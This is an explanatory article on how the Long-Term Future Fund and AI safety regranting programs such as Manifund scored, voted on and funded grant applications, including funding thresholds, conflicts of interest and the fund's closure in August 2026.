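# Grant evaluation at the Long-Term Future Fund and AI safety regranting programs

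## The Long-Term Future Fund, regranting and the terms used

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that pooled donations and made small grants. In its later years, most of these went to people working on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. The LTFF was one of four donation funds in EA Funds, which was part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. A small group of fund managers, rather than the donors, read the applications, decided which to support and sometimes published their reasons.

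The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) founded EA Funds in 2017. The two organizations separated in 2020, and in 2025 they announced plans to merge again that July. By August 2026, EA Funds counted more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or an average of roughly $42,000 each. The fund's remit was longtermist, meaning it covered anything likely to improve the distant future, including work against pandemics, but AI came to dominate over time.

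Asya Bergal (2023) described how the fund worked in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, written as she stepped down after two years as its chair. The managers generally spent three to ten hours a week on it alongside other jobs, and EA Funds had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. The grants she was proudest of included those to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety; AXRP, a podcast of interviews with researchers; and SERI MATS, a training program for new researchers.

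The fund grew much faster than its staff. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and funded 263 of them for about $9.1 million, an average of $34,600 each. Bergal had replaced three fixed application rounds a year with rolling applications, which she thought brought in good projects that no other funder was seeing. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, funding across the field shrank and still more people applied. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund approved 159 of 825 applications over eleven months, or 19.3%. The rate was about 30% the year before, though the two counts may not treat quick rejections in the same way.

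Managers can't have spent long on a typical application. The fund asked them for at least five hours a week, and Bergal admitted that in practice they worked less. Even ten managers working five hours every week of the year would have had 2,600 hours in total, just under three for each of the 878 applications. By 2023 a single manager looked at most applications, with Bergal as a second reviewer. She wrote that the fund's culture had gone from "lively epistemic forum" to "solitary grantmaking machine".

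In regranting, donors give budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who each decide where their share of the money goes. Regrantors don't need a committee's agreement and can offer money to projects that never applied. Manifund, an online platform for charitable funding, has run a regranting program for AI safety every year since 2023. By July 2026, Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counted 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million. The average grant was about $15,000, well under half the LTFF's average.

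Bergal pointed out that regrantors pick the grants that excite them most and work on them when they have time, whereas an LTFF manager had to get through a queue of applications. She thought that perhaps the LTFF should become a set of regrantors too. She guessed that it would then miss some good projects that had reached it only through the application form, but that the managers might find the work easier to sustain. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, had left the LTFF and was a Manifund regrantor by 2023.

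The two programs also differ in how much they publish. Manifund publishes every regrant with the regrantor's write-up, and has advised people whose grants are unsuitable for publication to apply to other funders, including the LTFF. At the LTFF, Bergal stopped requiring detailed public reports when applications overwhelmed the managers, and she let some grants stay private. Those private grants made up 11% of the money the fund recommended between January 2022 and April 2023, so any study of its decisions based on public records is incomplete.

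### Estimates, intuitions and scores

An explicit estimate is a written calculation of a grant's expected value or cost-effectiveness. A rough one is called a back-of-the-envelope calculation, or BOTEC. As an invented example, suppose someone asks for $35,000 to spend six months on AI safety research. A fund manager might write that the grant has a 10% chance of starting a research career that would not otherwise happen, and that such a career is worth $1 million to the fund's donors. The expected value is then $100,000, nearly three times the cost. A colleague who thinks 10% is far too high can change it to 2%, which lowers the expected value to $20,000, less than the grant costs.

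Intuition is an overall judgment of a grant that isn't derived from a written calculation, but it can be well informed. A manager may have read the applicant's earlier papers, talked to a former supervisor and seen twenty similar projects fail, and then conclude that this one is worth funding. That judgment could easily rest on more evidence than the calculation above, whose two inputs were made up, but other people can't check it step by step.

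LTFF managers rated applications on a scale from −5 to +5. The scale has no unit, so a grant rated +4 is not known to do twice as much good as one rated +2, and donors cannot use the scores to compare LTFF grants with those of a fund that uses a different scale. The scores also don't show how managers reached them. One manager may work through a calculation and convert the answer to a +3, while another may read the proposal and feel that it deserves a +3.

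The fund used its scores as a kind of measurement. In EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020), a report on that month's grants, the managers wrote that high-quality applications had doubled since the previous round, with quality measured by the average manager score. This finding reflects the managers' opinions of the applications, and showing that the projects achieved twice as much would take separate evidence. In *April 2023*, Bergal (2023) calculated that the higher bar the fund adopted at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of its grants from earlier that year. She noted that this result holds only if the managers' ratings were consistent. The percentage would mean little if, for example, managers used a +2 differently in March and December.

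It is hard to say how often scores were based on a calculation, because the fund had no rule requiring one. When a donor asked in 2023 what share of evaluations involved a back-of-the-envelope calculation (BOTEC), the reply under the Long-Term Future Fund's April report was that each manager decided whether to make one.

The uneven spread of payoffs is one reason to doubt that calculations would settle much. In hits-based giving, funders accept that most grants will achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. EA Funds describes the expected returns on early-stage work as following a power law, a distribution in which a handful of cases account for most of the total. If a funder makes a hundred grants of $35,000 each, and ninety-nine come to nothing while one produces something worth $10 million, the set returns almost three times its cost. A funder who rejected that one applicant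 would have had no return, however well it chose the other ninety-nine.

This makes both explicit estimates and intuition less reliable. An explicit estimate now depends mostly on the small probability of an enormous success, which is the hardest input to know. Someone who sees a real hit once in a hundred grants also gets very little practice at recognizing them, and a grant's failure reveals very little about whether making it was a mistake. While raising money for its 2026 program, Manifund argued that a few successes can prove a program's value because giving is hits-based. This holds only if the successes are large enough to justify the cost of everything else the program funded, and if those projects would have struggled without the program.

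### The closure of August 2026

On August 11, 2026, Caleb Parikh, who by then led the fund, announced in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and the other managers were stepping back and that the fund would close. He presented the reasons as his own and said his colleagues might disagree with some of them.

Part of the case was that the field no longer needed the fund as much as it once had. Few others were making AI safety grants in 2017; by 2026 several funders ran large programs, and employees of AI companies were expected to give away billions. Parikh thought that getting this money to good projects was limited less by hours of evaluation than by the ability to notice important considerations that others had underrated and act on them. He thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop that ability. Full-time grantmakers spend little time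 building organizations or doing technical work, so in his view they rarely know any area deeply enough to back an unfashionable idea with conviction, and their past commitments make it hard to change course quickly. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who mostly did the sort of work it funded. By 2026 other work seemed more valuable to those people. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started his own funding platform, Lightcone Commons.

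Parikh's remaining reason was legal. EA Funds was by then part of CEA, and many of the grants that most excited him also created the most legal risk for CEA. These were grants to individuals, to for-profit companies, or for work close to policy and advocacy. He found himself adjusting what he would consider to what CEA could comfortably handle. He called this a reasonable trade for CEA, but not one he wanted to make himself. The fund's list of grants, at least toward the end, is therefore an imperfect guide to what its managers thought best.

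A former manager, commenting on Bergal's reflections in 2023, disagreed with Parikh's view of part-time work and argued that the fund should hire people with more time even if they had less expertise. The commenter wrote that busy part-timers relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions of an applicant, so applicants they already knew had a much better chance, and ambitious new organizations were harder to fund because they took longer to assess. Bergal was fairly confident that lowering the standard for managers would lead to worse grants. She had seen weaker evaluators reject proposals she thought very good and miss considerations that made others bad. Neither offered data on outcomes. They disagreed about whether good intuition comes more from time spent on the application or from time spent doing the work, and the LTFF had chosen to rely on the second.

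About $3.7 million remained to be spent. According to Parikh's post for EA Funds, three-quarters of it, about $2.8 million, was to go to existing LTFF applications and other longtermist projects, with the LTFF's managers making the final decisions. Most of the $2.8 million was to go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, where evaluators rank projects and several funders share the cost of the ones they agree on. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, was a seed grant for a successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund. Some managers also planned to keep making grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which the LTFF's grantmaking team set up in December 2023 to work only on AI risk, according to ARM Fund's *Grants*.

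Habryka was an LTFF manager while running the platform that would receive most of the LTFF's last money. Lightcone agreed to waive its usual 5% fee, which would have been $140,000 on the full $2.8 million. One reader replied that they were less worried about fees than about personal ties, since in such a small field many recipients were bound to be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was acceptable as long as everyone recognized it. By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided.

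EA Funds retired the LTFF name instead of keeping it under new managers. Parikh's reason was that the LTFF's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgment, so a new team using the name would start with a reputation it had not earned. When EA Funds and CEA announced their merger in 2025, they had already said they would consider renaming any fund whose staff changed sharply, and named the LTFF as the most likely case. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) likewise explains that the charity, which had relied on the LTFF to allocate some of its donors' money, will not apply its assessment of the old fund to the new one.

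If Parikh is right, the scoring scale and the voting rules mattered rather little, since a new team could have inherited them along with the name. Bergal listed two managers who had left since she joined in 2020, three more who had joined and left in that time, and a number of temporary ones. Several overlapping groups of people therefore made the LTFF's eight hundred grants over nine years, so on Parikh's argument the success of an early grant is weak evidence about the judgment of those who were there at the end.

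The Transformative AI Fund takes the opposite approach to staffing. Its full-time head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, and at its launch the fund was hiring a full-time grantmaker to work with him. Parikh stays on as an adviser. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the fund makes early-stage grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, mainly to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It funds work on biological and nuclear dangers only where they overlap with AI.

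EA Funds promised quarterly reports with breakdowns of the new fund's spending and sample write-ups of its reasoning, and asked donors to judge the fund by them. The first report was due by the end of 2026. Searches in early December, before that deadline, found none. The fund has also agreed to an evaluation by Giving What We Can, planned for early 2027, when it should have some grants to evaluate.

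## How an application was scored and voted on at the Long-Term Future Fund

People applied to the LTFF through an open form. Fund managers rejected applications that were out of scope or clearly too weak, at one stage about 40% of the total. The chair assigned each remaining application to a principal investigator (PI), the fund manager responsible for investigating it. The PI read the application in detail and often interviewed the applicant or sent questions. A PI could also read the applicant's earlier work, contact references or ask an outside expert. The PI then wrote a short assessment of the project's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and gave the application a score from −5 to +5.

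Linch Zhang, a fund manager, and Caleb Parikh described the vote in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023). Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved a grant if the average was above its threshold, which was then 2.9 and had earlier varied between 2.0 and 2.5. In the discussion of *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), someone asked how many people rated each application. The answer was two or three, with more for applications near the threshold and for those where a mistake would matter most. Elsewhere in the discussion, a manager wrote that the vast majority of grants had one evaluator and that the chair then checked the result. Both answers can be true if the chair's check counted as a rating, in which case most averages came from just two people.

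The LTFF team's other fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), adopted the same procedure. Its *Our grantmaking process* listed the stages after the vote. Reviewers with knowledge the managers lacked, particularly of charity law, checked each approved grant, and almost all the grants passed. The fund then notified the applicant, who signed the paperwork with a grant administrator and received the money.

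The LTFF had a similar stage early on. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) published its *April 2019 grant recommendations*, CEA still had to approve the 23 grants. It had to confirm that each one fitted CEA's charitable purposes and that it could practically make the payment. Habryka, already a fund manager, guessed that one or two would fall through for practical reasons.

Habryka also estimated that each grant cost CEA about $2,000 to process, mostly in staff time, and used this to explain why very small grants were hard to make. The minimum grant was then $10,000. A reader objected that a grant is worth making whenever its benefit exceeds the money plus the processing cost, so a $5,000 grant that does $50,000 worth of good is clearly worth making. The arithmetic is sound. The managers seem to have dropped the minimum later, since the fictional but representative grants that Zhang and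 Parikh drew up in 2023 include one of $2,500.

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer. The average wait was about two months, while the fund's website promised a reply within eight weeks. One manager told Zhang's questioners that the higher threshold was probably adding to the delays, because borderline projects were now better and took more deliberation.

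### What a PI had to go on

One common reason for rejection that Habryka listed in 2019 was that a plan seemed good but he couldn't judge the applicant in the time he had. He estimated that evaluating an applicant he didn't know would take another five to ten hours of interviews, testimonials and analysis, or 250 to 500 hours for fifty such applicants. Without this work, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good.

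Managers had under three hours per application in 2022–23, so they can't have met that standard routinely. Even if they had spent no time on the weakest 40%, they would have had only about five hours for each of the others, which also had to cover reading, writing and voting.

Fund managers saved time partly by relying on people they trusted. Habryka had never dealt directly with about six of the fourteen grantees he wrote up in April 2019, but for most applications somebody on the team knew somebody who knew the applicant. He gave some weight to a referral from the economist Tyler Cowen, but less than he might have because he didn't know how freely Cowen recommended people. In 2023 a manager wrote that they spent less time checking whether a project might damage anyone's reputation if Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, had already backed it.

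Experts could also settle a decision. In 2019, Alex Turner, a PhD student, asked for money to study how to limit an AI system's unintended effects on its surroundings. Habryka thought this line of research very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems of AI safety, but he admired how Turner had taught himself the mathematics and published his ideas early for criticism. Other researchers whose judgment Habryka trusted were excited about the research itself. Without their enthusiasm, Habryka wrote, he would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none. The fund gave Turner $30,000.

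### Voting in rounds and voting on a rolling basis

In the April 2019 round, Long-Term Future Fund managers voted on about a hundred applications together. The five managers and two advisers each had a column in a shared spreadsheet, where they scored applications from −5 to +5. They reviewed the applications mostly on their own at first, and abstained where they had a conflict of interest. Then they met by video to discuss every application that at least one person liked, agreed on who would contact applicants and references, and changed many of their scores. By the end, almost every successful application had at least two fairly strong supporters.

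Some managers were unhappy with this. Habryka thought it encouraged too much consensus, because many of the highest-scoring applications were ones that everybody considered vaguely good but nobody was necessarily excited about. Partway through the month, the managers tried having each person propose one list of grants for 15% of the budget and another for 45%. The fund would make each grant on a manager's 15% list mostly on that manager's judgment, unless a colleague vetoed it. The managers then added up the proposals in the 45% lists until the money ran out. With five managers, the 15% lists could have accounted for up to 75% of the budget.

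They used the second method, but it only added one grant and removed another. This is weak evidence that the voting rule hardly matters, because the same five people had already spent weeks discussing the applications and moving toward one another's scores. A manager with an unusual favorite may have given up on it, or persuaded the others, before the new rule applied. A fair test would have required collecting the 15% lists before the first meeting.

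In a fixed round, managers compared a batch of applications and divided a known sum among them. After Bergal introduced rolling applications, managers no longer had a batch, so they had to compare each application with a threshold and guess whether better ones would arrive later. They also talked to each other less. When asked in September 2023 which grants were most controversial, one manager replied that they had been too busy to discuss many grants, so there had been little opportunity for controversy.

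The order of the steps also changed. In 2019, managers scored first and discussed afterwards, although a shared spreadsheet would have made it easy to see a colleague's scores. Under the PI system, the other managers voted after the PI. At the ARM Fund, they read the PI's assessment before scoring, and the fund doesn't mention hiding the PI's score from them.

This makes the later scores better informed, since the PI has usually learned things that aren't in the application, but also less independent. If each manager's score has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two managers have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of an average of n scores is σ × √([1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n). In an invented case with three managers and a typical error of 1.5 points each, the average is typically off by about 0.9 points if their errors are unrelated. If reading the same write-up gives their errors a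 correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by about 1.2 points, and most of the benefit of asking three people is lost. Both figures are larger than the 0.4 points by which the fund raised its threshold in the summer of 2023.

### What a score meant

In 2019, the managers' rule was to vote positively for a good idea and negatively for a bad one. By August 2023, the fund was rejecting applications with an average vote of +2. If the managers still followed that rule, these were applications that they on the whole thought were good.

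Scores also took cost into account. Zhang and Parikh wrote that managers asked whether a grant was a good enough use of their limited money. Their fictional examples include $4,000 for an expert to spend three weeks with a biosecurity organization and $120,000 for a year of research on how language models work internally. Both could have scored +4, but the larger grant would have to achieve far more to do so.

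Zhang and Parikh warned against reading the scores as rough measures of cost-effectiveness. When scoring an application, managers generally tried to judge how likely it was to reach the threshold. If it was clearly above or below, they didn't score it with much care.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager thinks one project is worth three times its cost and another thirty times. If both are clearly worth funding, the manager might give each a +4. This is sensible for someone with a few hours a week, because more work on either score wouldn't change the decision. But the fund would then have no record that one project looked ten times as cost-effective as the other, and anyone who later checked whether higher scores went with better results would be using scores that the managers had never tried to get right.

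The threshold also rose from 2.5 in June 2023 to 2.9 in August, so an application with an average of 2.7 would have passed in June and failed in August. The managers who scored it in June were deciding whether it belonged above 2.5, and may not have considered whether it belonged above 2.9. Parikh had to use such scores when he ranked six months of applications to show donors what more money would buy. He and Zhang cautioned that the final ranking probably didn't represent any individual manager's views very well.

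### What averaging protected against and what it lost

The invented scores below show how the rule worked at the 2.9 threshold of August 2023.

| Managers' scores | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | Funded |
| 5, 5, 4, −3 | 2.75 | Rejected |
| 5, 5, 4, −2 | 3.00 | Funded |
| 5, 5, −3 | 2.33 | Rejected |
| 5, 5, 5, −3 | 3.00 | Funded |

The project with four scores of 3 is funded although nobody is enthusiastic about it, while the project with scores of 5, 5, 4 and −3 is rejected despite having three strong supporters. Raising the critic's score by one point would reverse that rejection, so a manager who wanted to block a project had a reason to exaggerate. With only three scores, which was typical by late 2023, the highest possible scores from two managers could not outweigh a −3 from the third.

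Whether this is a good result depends on why the critic voted −3. Perhaps the critic has worked with the applicant and knows that they mislead their funders, which the other managers couldn't have learned from the proposal. The average then prevents a bad grant. But the critic might think that the whole line of research is useless, as Habryka more or less thought of Turner's. If a few projects produce most of the value, a fund that needs nearly everybody to agree will miss some of them, since people often disagree about unusual ideas before those ideas succeed. The average is 2.75 in both cases, so managers had to read the write-ups or talk to each other to learn the critic's reason.

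The disagreements that managers described to Zhang's questioners were often of this sort. Managers disagreed about applications with both a large possible benefit and a serious risk, such as a promising project in a sensitive area from someone with a worrying history. They also disagreed about research that one manager thought could help save the world and others thought worthless, and about how much a good track record or a respected endorsement should count when nobody at the fund believed in the idea itself. One manager had the impression that disputes were more common when the route to impact was indirect, as in forecasting, outreach or some governance work. If so, averaging probably favored technical research somewhat, even if no manager intended it to.

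Managers also disagreed about pay. The fund normally paid people about 70% of what they could have earned elsewhere, which for a computer science graduate student could be far more than a normal academic stipend. Managers differed on whether to pay these students at the fund's usual rate or match the stipend. A low score could therefore mean that a manager liked the project but thought the applicant was asking for too much money. An applicant who saw only the average score would not know whether to ask for less or propose a different project.

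### The criteria

At least one manager didn't want the fund to have fixed criteria. When asked about their general criteria for evaluating opportunities, this manager admitted that the lack of a rubric made decisions harder for applicants to predict, but said that publishing one would encourage people to design their projects to satisfy it or to look prestigious. The manager preferred to make concrete predictions about projects and see whether they came true, and expected each colleague to have different criteria.

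The ARM Fund did publish a list. Its managers disagree about which dangers from AI matter most and when they might arise, but they broadly agree on what to look for:

- They want a theory of change, meaning a concrete account of how the work would reduce the risk from AI. They will accept a vaguer account if the project seems good enough.
- They look at the applicant's track record, preferably in related work. Someone new to AI safety can make up for this with other signs of ability.
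- They ask what additional money would achieve. A researcher who does good work with $100,000 may have no good use for millions.
- They accept a high risk of failure if success would be very valuable, in keeping with hits-based giving.
- They value what a grant might teach them and other funders. The team first funded Robert Miles's videos partly to learn whether explaining AI safety to the public could work, at a time when other funders doubted it.
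- They consider the health of the field, which includes avoiding people who might commit academic fraud or make others afraid to speak openly.
- They look for ways in which the project could do serious harm.

The fund attached no weights to these criteria and gave no rule for turning them into a score between −5 and +5. It expected to set its threshold between 2.5 and 3, much like the LTFF's. But two funds with the same scale and threshold can still have different standards if one fund's managers score more generously.

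Zhang describes a typical borderline applicant at the Long-Term Future Fund, who is finishing or has just finished a degree at a leading university and wants a stipend for independent research. The managers don't find the proposal especially compelling, but the applicant shows some evidence of interest in the field and above-average ability. More dedication, a stronger track record or signs of exceptional talent would raise Zhang's opinion. Dishonesty, a tendency to take risky actions without consulting others, or even rumors of bad behavior too minor for a formal investigation would lower it. Most of these factors concern the person more than the project, which is understandable when the main hope is that a beginner will turn out to be unusually good.

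The managers considered this process too light for larger grants. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) took questions that December, Habryka wrote that the managers couldn't evaluate an organization's work well enough to justify giving it $1 million a year, or even $500,000. Another manager agreed but thought the fund could grow into that role, perhaps with separate teams for small and large grants. The fund already held renewals of small grants to a higher standard than first grants. It was willing to back people who would probably fail, but once it could see that a project wasn't working, it had no reason to pay for a second year.

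### Screening for harm

Zhang and Parikh wrote that the Long-Term Future Fund would never support a project its managers believed to be net harmful in expectation, however much money the fund had. The ARM Fund says it tries to screen out grants with a high enough probability of causing serious harm. Its managers worry especially about work that speeds up AI progress or makes dangerous systems look safe.

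These rules can lead to different decisions. For example, a project might have a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm. Its expected value is 9 − 5 = 4 units, so it passes the LTFF's test, but a manager applying the ARM Fund's test might reject it because of the 10% chance of serious harm.

Averaging scores did not reliably catch such projects. In the last row of the table, one manager gives a grant −3, perhaps because of a danger the others hadn't noticed, and it still passes. In 2019 that manager could have vetoed it. Zhang and Parikh's 2023 description does not include a veto, so a worried manager would have had to give an even lower score or persuade the others to change theirs.

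### Conflicts of interest

Managers often knew the applicants. In 2019, managers noted their possible conflicts of interest in the spreadsheet, and their colleagues decided whether they should withdraw from the vote. *Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020) contains a draft policy that would have made this process more formal and supplemented CEA's rules on grants to a manager's own organization.

Under the draft, a manager could not vote on a grant to a close relative, a current partner or anyone they had been in a relationship with in the past year. A manager who lived with an applicant could still vote, but the fund would have to publish the connection if it made the grant. Managers would also disclose close friendships, with about four hours a month together as a guide, and joint projects involving at least $10,000 or more than 50 hours of work. They would not need to disclose ordinary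 friendships.

Several readers of the Long-Term Future Fund's *Request for Feedback* thought this was too lax. One wanted managers to recuse themselves when an applicant was a close friend or current collaborator. Another saw little downside to recusal, since the manager could still tell colleagues what they knew and leave the vote to them.

Habryka replied that a single manager investigated most grants, and that often only one or two people at the fund knew enough to judge them, who were also the people most likely to know the applicant. The whole team could spend at most about an hour together on a grant, which wasn't enough for the expert to pass on everything they knew. If the expert withdrew, either the grant would fail or the others would approve it because they trusted the expert. He preferred to seek more outside references and perhaps give the conflicted manager's vote less weight.

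His argument is plausible, but it applies to more than conflicts of interest. If the other managers would mostly have been trusting the expert when they voted on an application from the expert's friend, they probably did the same when the expert didn't know the applicant. An average of three scores would then contain little more than one person's opinion. Habryka's alternative also relied on publishing conflicts so that donors could judge them, and this became harder once the fund published less about its grants.

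### Legal and reputational limits

The law limited what the fund could support. In Zhang's 2023 question session, one manager said that the charity then hosting EA Funds might not allow grants to projects aimed at legislation. By 2026, the legal risk to CEA affected which grants Parikh would consider. In his closing announcement for EA Funds, he wrote that most of the fund's grants caused CEA no difficulty, but that some could also have damaged the reputation of CEA and of effective altruism, and that many of the difficult ones took a disproportionate amount of time.

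In 2019 CEA carried out its checks after the vote, so a grant that failed them would still have had a score. When a manager avoids a whole type of grant in advance, there may be no score or rejection to study. The fund's records wouldn't show how large this effect is.

Parikh thought CEA's caution was reasonable, but said he would prefer to make more of these grants and believed the other managers felt much the same. These grants are still within the scope of the Transformative AI Fund, and as he understood it, EA Funds and CEA were working on ways to make them easier to approve.

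## The funding threshold and the marginal grant examples

The score an application needed depended on how much money the fund had. Suppose the managers have scored every application for the next six months. They sort the applications by average score and add up the costs from the top until the budget runs out. The threshold then lies between the score of the last project they can afford and that of the next one down. Here are six invented applications.

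| Application | Average score | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| B | 3.6 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| C | 3.1 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| D | 2.8 | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| E | 2.4 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| F | 1.9 | $30,000 | $280,000 |

With $200,000, the fund can pay for A, B, C and D by setting the threshold at 2.5. With $100,000, it can pay only for A and B, so the threshold has to rise to at least 3.1, which excludes C and D even though they are as good as before.

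Someone who gives $50,000 to a fund that already has $200,000 pays for E, the marginal grant. E scored 2.4, while the four projects above it average 3.4. In the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2023 post on marginal grants, Zhang and Parikh wrote that donors sometimes assume their money will support a charity's average work, or even its best. They wanted donors to ask what one more dollar would add.

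Applications to the real fund arrived all year, so the managers never had a complete list. In effect, they had to set a threshold in advance, guess how many applications would pass it and what those would cost, and change the threshold if they guessed wrong.

### How the threshold changed

The LTFF's threshold was 2.0 before November 2022. One manager recalled in Zhang's question session that in 2021 and 2022 the fund tried to keep its standard roughly level with Open Philanthropy's, on the idea that longtermist funders should share one. At the end of 2022 the whole field had less money, and the LTFF raised its threshold to 2.5.

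According to EA Funds (2023), Bergal estimated the new bar for this first rise by looking at funding gaps and available resources across longtermist organizations. EA Funds then calculated that the grants above the bar would cost about $1 million a month, and tried to raise that much. The bar didn't rise because the fund had run out of money. EA Funds set the threshold before the budget, the reverse of the order in the invented example.

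By the summer of 2023 the fund was short of cash. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that it had spent about $1 million a month from March to May and had $992,870 in reserve on July 3, enough for about one month of grants. Since the managers didn't know how much more would come in, they put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above the threshold. Bergal expected to make several of these grants once the fund raised more money. For the applicants, the hold had much the same effect as a higher threshold, except that the fund could lift the hold later without rescoring the grants.

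The threshold was 2.9 in August. In September, the managers were still holding some grants that fell between the old and new thresholds while they waited for donations or tried to interest other funders.

EA Funds wanted $6.2 million for the LTFF over the next six months, with $6 million for grants and $200,000 toward running costs. Open Philanthropy had stopped giving the fund a guaranteed amount and was temporarily adding $2 to every $1 that others donated, up to $3.5 million. Parikh expected about $700,000 in donations without any special effort. The match would turn this into $2.1 million, leaving $4.1 million to raise. Another $2 million from donors would cover that, because Open Philanthropy would add $2.1 million by matching the first $1.05 million. By September 13 the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, which allowed it to spend about $550,000 a month,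 a little over half of what it wanted.

The managers didn't all agree on how low to set the funding threshold. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, including the match, would pay for some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, partly because many graduates of the SERI MATS training program had just applied to continue their research. But he was unsure about the value of funding beyond about $2 million. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund between a third and half of the AI safety applications in a batch he had looked at.

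If the LTFF's standard had matched Open Philanthropy's in 2022, then by mid-2023 the LTFF was rejecting projects better than some that Open Philanthropy was funding. A manager told Zhang's questioners that this was probably true, and that the typical longtermist grantmaker at Open Philanthropy would probably agree. Rejected applicants couldn't simply go to Open Philanthropy instead, which had no open application for technical AI safety research at the time. A manager who worked at both organizations estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programs.

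The fund's later accounts describe the threshold without giving a number. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that it had risen a few times because of the cash shortage, peaked around September 2023, and returned to about its early 2023 level. That level would be near 2.5 if managers still used the scale in the same way. The peak may have been higher than 2.9, since that figure dates from August. Donors had by then used up all of Open Philanthropy's matching money.

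In December 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund announced that it would try returning to fixed application rounds, partly to reset its funding threshold. The managers believed that there were now many more good projects, and that many of these had less money available than before. Both changes would tend to raise the threshold, but the announcement didn't include a number. People who couldn't wait for the round could use a fast track, where the bar would be substantially higher.

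When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, almost all the applications from people who had agreed to the transfer went into Lightcone Commons. Evaluators there rank projects by priority, so a manager no longer has to decide whether a project deserves a score of 2.4 or 2.6.

### Why the fund didn't save for bad years

A fund can keep its threshold steady by saving money when donations are high and spending it when they are low. The LTFF did this over months, so if August's donations were unusually high, it might spread the extra money over September and October. It generally didn't smooth its spending over years. Instead, it would lower the threshold or look harder for applicants after a windfall, and raise the threshold or send applicants to other funders after a shortfall.

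Zhang and Parikh gave several reasons for this policy in the Long-Term Future Fund's post. The managers weren't experts on when longtermist money would do the most good, and thought donors should decide that by choosing when to give. The fund also couldn't invest aggressively, so holding money in its bank account probably cost more than leaving it with a foundation or a rich individual. Donors had also complained about funds that were slow to spend. By contrast, Open Philanthropy tried to make the best grants it could over decades, and the Patient Philanthropy Fund planned over centuries. Zhang and Parikh said they were open to changing the policy if donors felt strongly about it.

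The argument about donors depends on people giving more when the threshold is high, and in 2023 they did. But the increase took a public appeal and several months, during which the fund held or rejected projects it would have paid for in the spring. A reserve of three or four months' spending would have covered much of that gap without anyone having to forecast future donations.

One manager told Zhang's questioners that the value of research spending probably grows roughly with the logarithm of the total, so it was prudent to spread spending over the years. Under that rule, an extra dollar does twice as much good when the field is spending $50 million as when it is spending $100 million. Swings in the LTFF's own spending probably did more harm than their small effect on the field's total would suggest, because so few of its applicants were also applying to Open Philanthropy.

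### Grants at five budgets

To show donors what different amounts would buy, Parikh ranked the previous six months of applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. He then grouped them by how much money the fund would need to reach them. He and Zhang picked applications at random from each group, and Zhang altered and blended these to make fictional ones. The table gives some of the fictional applications from the Long-Term Future Fund's post. Each row lists projects that the fund probably wouldn't support with only the amount in the row above.

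| Money for six months | Threshold | Examples of added grants |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD graduate to spend a year looking for new ways in which advanced AI models fail; $40,000 for a four-month fellowship for a vital senior contractor at a leading AI safety organization |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety; $50,000 for a technology policy consultant to advise a US think tank on a new division for existential risk |
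| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a gifted recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety tests for nine months; $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts about AI and the future into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD graduate to change research areas, after an earlier grant for training had led to little; $10,000 for a project management workshop |
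| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $40,000 for a junior software engineer to continue AI safety research for six months; $2,000 for a PhD student to present a paper at a prestigious conference |

With $1.2 million, for example, the fund would make all the grants in the first two groups and about $200,000 worth of those in the third. It already had roughly $1 million, including money firmly promised, and its August threshold of 2.9 fell between the second and third groups.

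The lowest and highest budgets weren't very realistic. Zhang and Parikh thought that with only $100,000, many managers would quit and the rest would spend more time referring applicants to other funders. With $10 million, they might start projects of their own or reconsider the policy on saving. The fund had never spent even $7.5 million in six months while its threshold was 2.0, because it received fewer good applications then than in 2023, when the same threshold cost more.

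Lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 2.0 would have added about $2.5 million of grants, a third of all the money above 2.0. This roughly fits Bergal's calculation that the rise in late 2022 would have ruled out 28% of that year's earlier grants. So many decisions were close. An average of two or three people's scores could easily be off by half a point, so other managers might have given many applicants in this range a different answer.

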